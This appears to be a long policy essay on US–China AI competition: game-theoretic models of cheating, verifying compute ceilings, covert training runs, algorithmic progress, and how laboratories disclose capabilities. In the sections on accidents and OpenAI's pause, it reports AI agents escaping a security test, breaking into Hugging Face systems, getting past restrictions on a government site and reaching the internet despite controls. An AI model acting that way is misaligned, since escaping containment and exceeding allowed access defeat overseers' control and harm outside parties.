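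In Gan's own simulation, a follower can overtake the leader and still lose the race. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits for the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen system. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader retakes it.

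In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line because knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Knowing that the approach worked was enough to redirect the efforts of OpenAI's rivals. Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States could secure a lasting win only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable China.

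They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change employers. If AI begins to improve itself, they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader.

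Their examples are mostly products that companies had released. A secret programme would publish nothing and give outsiders no model to copy, so a rival would have to rely on spies or departing staff. They are also only forecasting how self-improvement will go, and even a temporary lead could be decisive if its owner can do irreversible harm in a few months. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but object that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That is a strong reason not to race, but it does not show that the winner's lead would be harmless.

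The two countries' nuclear weapons are a better reason to doubt that one lead would end the contest. Fearon makes this case in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either to destroy almost all of its rival's weapons at once or to block almost any attack. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles simultaneously, using thousands of components it could never test together. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle weapons into position. Fearon points out that North Korea deters invasion despite its tiny economy, so even an enormous AI-driven boom would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another.

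This is a persuasive case that a lead could achieve only so much by force. It doesn't rule out large gains short of conquest, and Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds. It also may not calm a frightened government, because, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do. Deterrence depends on the T a would-be defector expects, and fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike is possible.

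Governments could respond by making themselves harder to defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States build up its resilience and its ability to counter AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race. In Gan's example with equal rivals, raising the decisive lead from 12 to 18 months makes cooperation last until month 22.8 instead of month 12.4. Stronger defences could therefore give monitors more time, even without improving detection.

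*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, presents a more pessimistic model. It starts with a one-round game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding wonder weapons, the possibility of a first strike, or repeated rounds makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repetition is the opposite of what Axelrod would lead one to expect.

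Repetition helps cooperation in the standard game because every round starts afresh. If the winner of one round starts the next one stronger, a longer future also makes winning now more valuable. Gan cites work by the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showing that this can lead to conflict even between well-informed rivals. Root finds that cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that a larger shared loss makes restraint easier to sustain. Both models therefore rely on governments recognising the danger, while Gan's shows how governments might pay to police an agreement even when each still prefers to cheat.

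### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people behave in a race with a single large prize. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, players chose Safe, to move one step forward, or Unsafe, to move one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

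The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

| One player's payoff per round | The rival chooses Safe | The rival chooses Unsafe |
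|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Leaving aside the prize and the setback, both players earn more if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe, so each round has the payoffs of Deadlock. The prize adds a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize of 100 by half a step. Even in the group with the highest risk, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

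Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others.

The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This held in every version of the analysis that included the rival's previous choice. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely statistically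 significant in one version and not significant in another. After a round in which only they had chosen Unsafe, players who were further behind were less likely to choose it again.

The players were members of the public playing for small sums, and the setback could hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both countries. Players also saw every move their rival made, so the experiment did not test detection. It does suggest that people in a race quickly copy a rival's dangerous move. A government that did the same would carry out the threat that reciprocity depends on, but it might also respond this way to a false alarm.

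## Secret training runs and unreleased models

A government's chance of catching a breakout in time depends on what its rival is hiding. "Secret training" can mean an undeclared data centre, forbidden work at a known data centre, or a finished model that a laboratory has not released. Only the first involves a new building that the other side could look for.

### What an outsider could learn, and when

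| What the rival hides | What an outsider could learn | Earliest likely moment |
|---|---|---|
| A site | Where it is and roughly how much computing it holds | During construction, before any training |
| Work at a known site | That the chips are busy, but seldom what they are doing | During the run, if an inspector or insider reports it |
| A finished model | That somebody has an ability no public model has | When the developer announces it, somebody leaks it or the model affects the outside world |

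Large data centres take many months to build, and their cooling equipment is hard to hide from satellites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps such sites. A rival may therefore find a data centre before anyone trains a model in it. If the agreement required both sides to list their sites, an unlisted one would also be hard to explain away.

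Forbidden work at a listed site leaves much less evidence. Most chips used to answer customers' questions can also train new models, according to a *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who uses it or how much, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Companies often rent computing power, and some of the contracts are secret.

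Once training has finished, an inspector can no longer observe it, and the resulting model is a computer file. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. A developer that lawfully trains a model but doesn't release it commits neither violation, yet the model could still give its owner a secret lead.

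### How much a covert project could do

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has tried to estimate how large a covert programme could be. Its scenario *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which Washington and Beijing act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They begin by tracking down the world's AI chips, most of which sit in enormous data centres. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent unaccounted for, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

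One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of which are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.25 per cent of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to about 0.5 per cent of the amount used for research, so the group expects it to advance slowly.

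By today's standards, though, 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.1 million. Judging by the power draw of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, half a million would need about 400 megawatts with current chips, not far below the fifth-largest known site. Chips should be more efficient by 2029, and a covert project could be spread across several sites, so it could be less conspicuous than this suggests.

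The covert project would be slow only compared with an authorised programme 200 times its size. That comparison is fair while authorised research continues under supervision and stays ahead. If everyone else has stopped, the covert project has a fixed target to reach, like the follower in Gan's model, and its absolute speed matters more.

MIRI wants everyone to stop, so its proposed limits are far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s. The table shows how long different amounts of hardware would take to reach two limits, again assuming that each chip runs at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second.

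| Training compute | 16 H100s | 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's limit) | 5 years | 83 minutes |
| 10^26 operations (the ceiling in the earlier example) | 495 years | 6 days |

A project just small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to exceed MIRI's training limit, but one as large as the project in *AI 2040* would exceed it within hours. A proposal that tolerates some hidden chips therefore depends on authorised work staying ahead of secret work, while a complete halt depends on finding nearly all of the hidden chips.

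MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the agreement, argues that the agreement would make it hard for countries to cheat by running large covert projects. The team also argues that few people know how to build frontier models, and that many of them would face strong social pressure not to join an illegal project. This second argument is more convincing for criminal gangs than for governments, which can appeal to patriotism and already employ thousands of people to work on secret weapons.

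### Whether detection would come before the end of a run

How long a covert project could stay hidden is harder to estimate than how many chips it could use. The AI Futures Project is very confident that no covert project exists in its scenario by 2040, about a decade after the two governments step in. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about the group's modelling, and the group's members began with different intuitions.

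A training run is much shorter than a decade. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses 100 days as its reference length. In that time, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations, 17 times the 10^26 ceiling. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of detection each month, enough to deter cheating in the ordinary repeated game, would miss a 100-day run 84 per cent of the time. With the 32 per cent monthly chance needed at T = 15, it would still miss 28 per cent of such runs.

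Those odds understate the chance of detecting a project that starts from nothing. It would have to acquire chips, recruit staff and run many experiments before its main training run, and the other side could notice any of these steps. If all that took two years, the 5 per cent monitor would have a 71 per cent chance of discovering it. A country that diverted an existing laboratory and its chips to forbidden work could skip most of the preparation, so undeclared work at a known site is probably the quicker route to a breakout.

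### What the laboratories knew first

Two episodes in late 2026 show how much more capable internal models can be than the public knows. One concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced on 26 October that an internal system had refuted it, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* Within a day, Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and credited it to an internal research version of its model Claude.

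Anthropic dates the discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, so the company knew for at least ten days before it told anyone else, and the model that made the discovery must have existed for longer. Chinese readers found out at the same time as everyone else. 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reported the news on 28 October and stressed that Claude had worked without human intervention.

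Before the announcement, a foreign government could have learned of the discovery only through inside information, not by watching for its effects. The result overturned a central assumption of computer science but made no real program faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm searches through every possibility, as older methods can, unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

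The other episode has more obvious military value. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot work out how much time passed between discovery and disclosure.

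*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some governments knew before the public did. The companies told Washington first, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch to newer encryption immediately. The Financial Times linked the warning to the two companies the next day, and they confirmed the link two days later.

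The official warnings also left the severity of the threat unclear. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

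### What Beijing could have guessed

Beijing had some clues before December. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The October results showed what internal models could do in theoretical computer science. A careful analyst might have concluded that American laboratories were probably testing their models on cryptography. But the analyst could not have inferred whether the tests had succeeded, because the same clues would have appeared if every test had failed.

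Released models are also an unreliable guide to what a developer can do, because developers can use far more computing in-house. OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rival that tested one copy of the same model would badly underestimate what the developer could do with it.

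Developers at a similar level may make the same discoveries at about the same time. Two companies, for example, refuted the hypothesis within about a day of each other, and both found cryptographic weaknesses. An American official who knew what American models could do in private might therefore guess what a Chinese laboratory at the same level could do. This method favours the side that is ahead. If Chinese developers are some months behind, as their public models suggest, Beijing could not infer an American discovery from its own laboratories' work until months after it was made.

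Accidents are another source of information. In July, an OpenAI research model that the company had never planned to release escaped from a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. If an ally can wait three months for news about its own website, a rival cannot count on accidents to reveal much in time.

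Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do. She thinks a faster, more transparent race might be safer because it would give both sides a shared picture of the risks. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. In 2026, development was extremely fast, but companies still chose what to reveal and when, which suggests that speed alone will not provide the clarity Kreps hopes for.

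### When the rival really has stopped

A country that keeps to a limit may have as much trouble proving that it has done so as its rival has proving a violation. OpenAI's pause in the autumn is a good test of this because the company had no treaty to evade and published a lot about what it did.

On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and a person had to stop the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

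| Date | What happened at OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | The agent reached the internet and OpenAI stopped its run | Nothing |
| About 26 September | The pause was under way | OpenAI had just announced it |
| 1 October | Training resumed | The last news was of a pause |
| 23 October | Training had been running for 22 days | OpenAI announced the restart |

The restart became public through a blog post, which KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* covered the same day. For about four weeks before then, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was probably still in force, but it had ended after about five days. This was not deception, because OpenAI had promised only to wait until it had fixed and tested its controls. But if a Chinese developer had paused in return and waited for news,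 it would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

Satellites might not have helped, because the pause covered only OpenAI's most capable models and the company could keep serving customers on the same kinds of chips. An earlier slowdown was even less visible. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company had paused one type of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that type on hold. Smaller runs continued. Outsiders cannot observe a run that has not begun, or check whether the company really intended to begin it.

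OpenAI has since explained its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is impressively fast for a company trying to contain its own models, but it does not let a foreign government confirm that anyone has given the order.

Restraint that a rival cannot see can be mistaken for cheating, and these false alarms weaken deterrence as well as trust. With the standard payoffs and the earlier sensor, which detects 80 per cent of cheating in a quarter, even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating if false alarms occur in more than about 32 per cent of honest quarters. A country that wants its rival to hold back must therefore be able to show that it is holding back too.

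An agreement could easily improve some of this by requiring developers to announce a pause or restart on the day it happens, which OpenAI had no reason to do in September. The other government would still need a way to check the announcement, because a developer that wanted to cheat would announce a pause without actually pausing.

### Who can see more

Beijing can learn much about American AI from public sources. American companies publish safety tests and accounts of their accidents, and they sometimes let outsiders investigate. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems the day before the company announced its restart. Newspapers can reveal what companies have not yet confirmed, as the Financial Times did with the cryptographic discoveries. Congress can also demand answers, and the Hugging Face break-in led to a Senate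 investigation.

Spies may learn more than the public does. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report whose authors learned that attackers had targeted a leading American company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. Beijing may therefore have known more about the October and December discoveries than the public did, though no public evidence shows this.

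DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release the weights of their models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights and test the model thoroughly without relying on the developer's own results, whereas most leading American models are available only through their makers' services. But released weights do not show whether the developer has a better model that it has not released.

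Chinese officials also publicise some of their building plans. Bloomberg drew on Chinese government statements to report on plans for 39 data centres with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Together, the data centres would have less than a quarter of the computing power of the covert project in *AI 2040*. These plans do not show that anyone managed to buy the chips.

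Beyond these voluntary disclosures, Washington has fewer sources. China has a broad state-secrets law and no free press or independent legislature that could force a laboratory to explain itself. American intelligence agencies may partly compensate for this.

This imbalance could undermine an agreement even if one side is easy to watch. Suppose Beijing has a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing an American violation, while Washington has a 3 per cent chance of noticing a Chinese one. Under the standard payoffs, a 5 per cent chance is enough to deter cheating, so China would gain by cheating but the United States would not. Washington could foresee this and refuse to sign, or start cheating itself. American openness would help only if Beijing mainly needed reassurance, as it would in a trust dilemma.

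American openness may also shrink. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when" about the cryptographic weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they also hide information that China would want when judging whether the US is keeping to a limit. The companies, too, have difficulty knowing what foreign rivals have done. They warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and did not claim to know whether a foreign laboratory had already found the same weaknesses.

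## Algorithmic progress and capability gains with disputed causes

A covert training run needs chips and electricity, which the other side can look for. It needs fewer chips each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Satellites can't detect this algorithmic progress, which takes place in code and in researchers' heads. It also makes a rival's successes harder to interpret. When Chinese models suddenly improve, officials in Washington have to work out whether a developer found a better method, copied an American model, obtained banned chips or broke a limit.

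### How researchers measure better methods

Developers train a model by showing it text and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Researchers can reduce the total arithmetic by redesigning the model, improving the rule for adjusting it or choosing better data. A "mixture of experts" model, for instance, has many specialised parts but uses only a few of them for each word, so it can hold more knowledge without doing more arithmetic. Such reductions multiply, so a design that halves the computing and a data set that cuts it by two-thirds together leave one-sixth of the original amount.

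Measuring the total saving is awkward because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, go out of date. A test that defeats every model one year may be trivial two years later, so few tests can rank both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting models and tests on a single scale. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which also paid for the work. It assumed that

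score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 per cent. The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let it compare models that had never taken the same test.

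It then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

The term k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained all the models in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

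That figure is uncertain. The three Llama generations gave annual gains of five, four and 20 times, and allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no gain to 50 times. The spread comes mostly from k, because the less capability extra compute adds, the more of the observed improvement the calculation attributes to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the result for Llama 3.1, the highest of the three, but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

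A post on the online forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a far higher estimate. One commenter objected that it relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Anyone can match such a model cheaply a year later. The commenter suggested separate figures for catching up with wasteful and efficient models, which seems right. A government that fears a covert project would want to know which kind of model it is trying to match.

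### Whether small projects benefit as much

A method can save a lot of compute in a huge training run and hardly any in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly undemanding level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. By contrast, the switch to a better rule for adjusting the model during training, and the changes that separate early transformers from modern ones, seemed to save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

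Ho and colleagues assumed that the annual gain is the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test it. If large runs benefit more, the sixfold figure may overstate how quickly a small hidden project can improve.

The same doubt applies to a country that obeys a compute ceiling. Davidson (2026) shows why with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year, then uses new methods to train another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But at the old scale of 10^25, the new methods produce a model that the old ones could have matched with 2.5 × 10^25, so they are only 2.5 times as efficient there. The rest of the apparent gain came from using the new methods in a bigger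 run.

A country that cannot make its runs bigger would get the smaller gain. Davidson, who asked whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, thinks the correction is slight if companies measure their progress every few months. If so, a ceiling on run size would slow algorithmic progress only a little.

### A ceiling that catches less each year

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example took 29 days to reach the 10^26 ceiling. After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model in about 19 hours with the same chips, or in 29 days with about 2,800 of them.

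| Annual gain from better methods | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

The last column uses the much stricter limit that MIRI proposed. At the central estimate, models that take 10^26 operations to train today could be trained below even that limit within three years, though the compute saving may be smaller in runs of that size.

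A fixed ceiling also permits more capable models every year. After two years at the sixfold rate, a run just below 10^26 operations would achieve what now takes 3.6 × 10^27. Inspectors could count every operation correctly and certify that both countries had complied, even though both had passed the capability level the ceiling was supposed to keep them below.

*The Closing Window* (2026) sets two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Algorithmic progress gradually undermines the second condition. Distributed training, in which many small clusters work on one model, threatens the first, because each cluster could be small enough to need no permit. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look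 for data traffic between clusters, but a competent cheater might disguise the traffic.

The obvious remedy is to lower the compute ceiling as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This works for methods that developers reveal. If a laboratory secretly finds a way to use 80 per cent less compute, nobody else will know to lower the ceiling, and the laboratory can do the equivalent of five times as much training under it. Each reduction also means inspecting more sites, including smaller ones. Negotiators who set a ceiling of 10^26 would need to divide it by nearly 7,800 over five years to keep pace with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency.

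Even a falling ceiling would miss most improvements to finished models. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it reviewed, including the European Union's at 10^25 operations, imposes any obligation based on the compute a model uses to answer questions. It still describes thresholds as useful for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. A bilateral agreement could likewise use them to trigger inspections, but deterrence would then depend on what the inspectors found.

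### Frontier models below the ceiling

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many had used far fewer, and that people often overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Anthropic has asked legislators since June to lower the figure to 10^25.

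Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had become the main source of capability gains. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if it did not limit how fast it did research. If he is right, a cap at that level would not restrain the best laboratory in either country.

The overestimates also affect measurements of algorithmic progress, because a calculation like the one by Ho and colleagues depends on accurate figures for training compute. If the newest models used a third of the compute that outsiders assumed, and the figures for older models were correct, then methods improved three times as much as the calculation shows.

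Forum users immediately saw that the disclosure could weaken verification. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would let everyone share new methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, sharing methods helps covert projects. Another user concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers hoped.

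Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5, took 3 × 10^26, and that methods discovered since then save about two-thirds, so matching it would still take 10^26. Negotiators would need to know how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and the average Claude model is a poor guide to that.

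*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan defines this loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text, with lower being better, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and assist people. He objects that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. So even a rival with access to a laboratory's compute records and loss curve could misjudge what the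 laboratory's models can do.

### Why compute still matters

Chips are still important. Kaplan himself called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and making artificial training data. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

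On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, so Anthropic's quarterly bill would pay for roughly 70 such runs. Much of that money goes on serving customers, but the comparison shows that a single training run can be a small share of a laboratory's computing. A ceiling on each run leaves the rest unrestricted, including the thousands of experiments that produce better methods.

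A government that wanted to slow its rival's algorithmic progress would therefore do better to restrict the rival's total research compute, which depends on how many chips it has. Such a limit would constrain a country that has to discover its own methods more than one that can copy them, as the follower can in Gan's model.

### What surprised people about DeepSeek

DeepSeek showed how confusing a sudden capability gain can be when it released R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that developers would need far fewer of its chips.

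The alarm centred on the $5.6 million training cost given in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules. The run used 2.79 million chip-hours, which the report priced at $2 each. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about one-thirtieth of a 10^26 ceiling and also below the European threshold, so the run would not have triggered either limit.

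DeepSeek had disclosed all of this in the report almost a month before the market fell. People were surprised partly because they hadn't been paying attention, and partly because they weren't sure whether to believe the figure.

Observers soon had at least three explanations. DeepSeek might have found better methods. It might have used distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and OpenAI said it had seen evidence of this. Or DeepSeek might have had more or better chips than it admitted. Over the following months, each explanation proved partly true, or at least nobody could rule it out.

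DeepSeek published its methods, and university researchers reproduced parts of the reasoning technique on small models within weeks. But the $5.6 million covered only the final run, as the technical report had stated, and left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over a billion dollars on servers. In a peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 and acknowledged owning some A100s, an older chip that the United States had also banned from sale to China. It denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models but accepted that V3's training data included web pages containing many answers those models had written.

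An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies to get around the chip export controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Outsiders learned a great deal about how R1 worked, but they still could not tell how much ingenuity, copying and hardware had each contributed to it.

### Five causes of the same gain

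| Cause of a capability gain | What it would break | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Original research | Nothing | Tightening the rule, if both sides agree |
| Distillation of a rival's model | The terms of the company that owns the model | Blocking accounts and limiting what the model reveals |
| Smuggled chips | American export law | Tracing shipments and prosecuting sellers |
| Stolen weights or methods | Criminal law | Better security, sanctions on the thieves |
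| A secret run above an agreed ceiling | The agreement itself | Ending one's own restraint |

Under a compute ceiling, only the secret training run would count as defection in the game-theoretic sense. Washington might resent the distillation, smuggling and theft just as much, but they would not break the agreement unless it covered them.

A benchmark score seldom shows which of these causes produced a gain. Suppose an American analyst puts the chance of a secret Chinese training run at 5 per cent. A Chinese model then makes a startling jump, which is three times as likely if the run happened as if it didn't. This raises the chance of a secret run to only about 14 per cent. Most of the remaining probability belongs to causes that call for a different response.

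Informed people disagree widely about distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. American officials had raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

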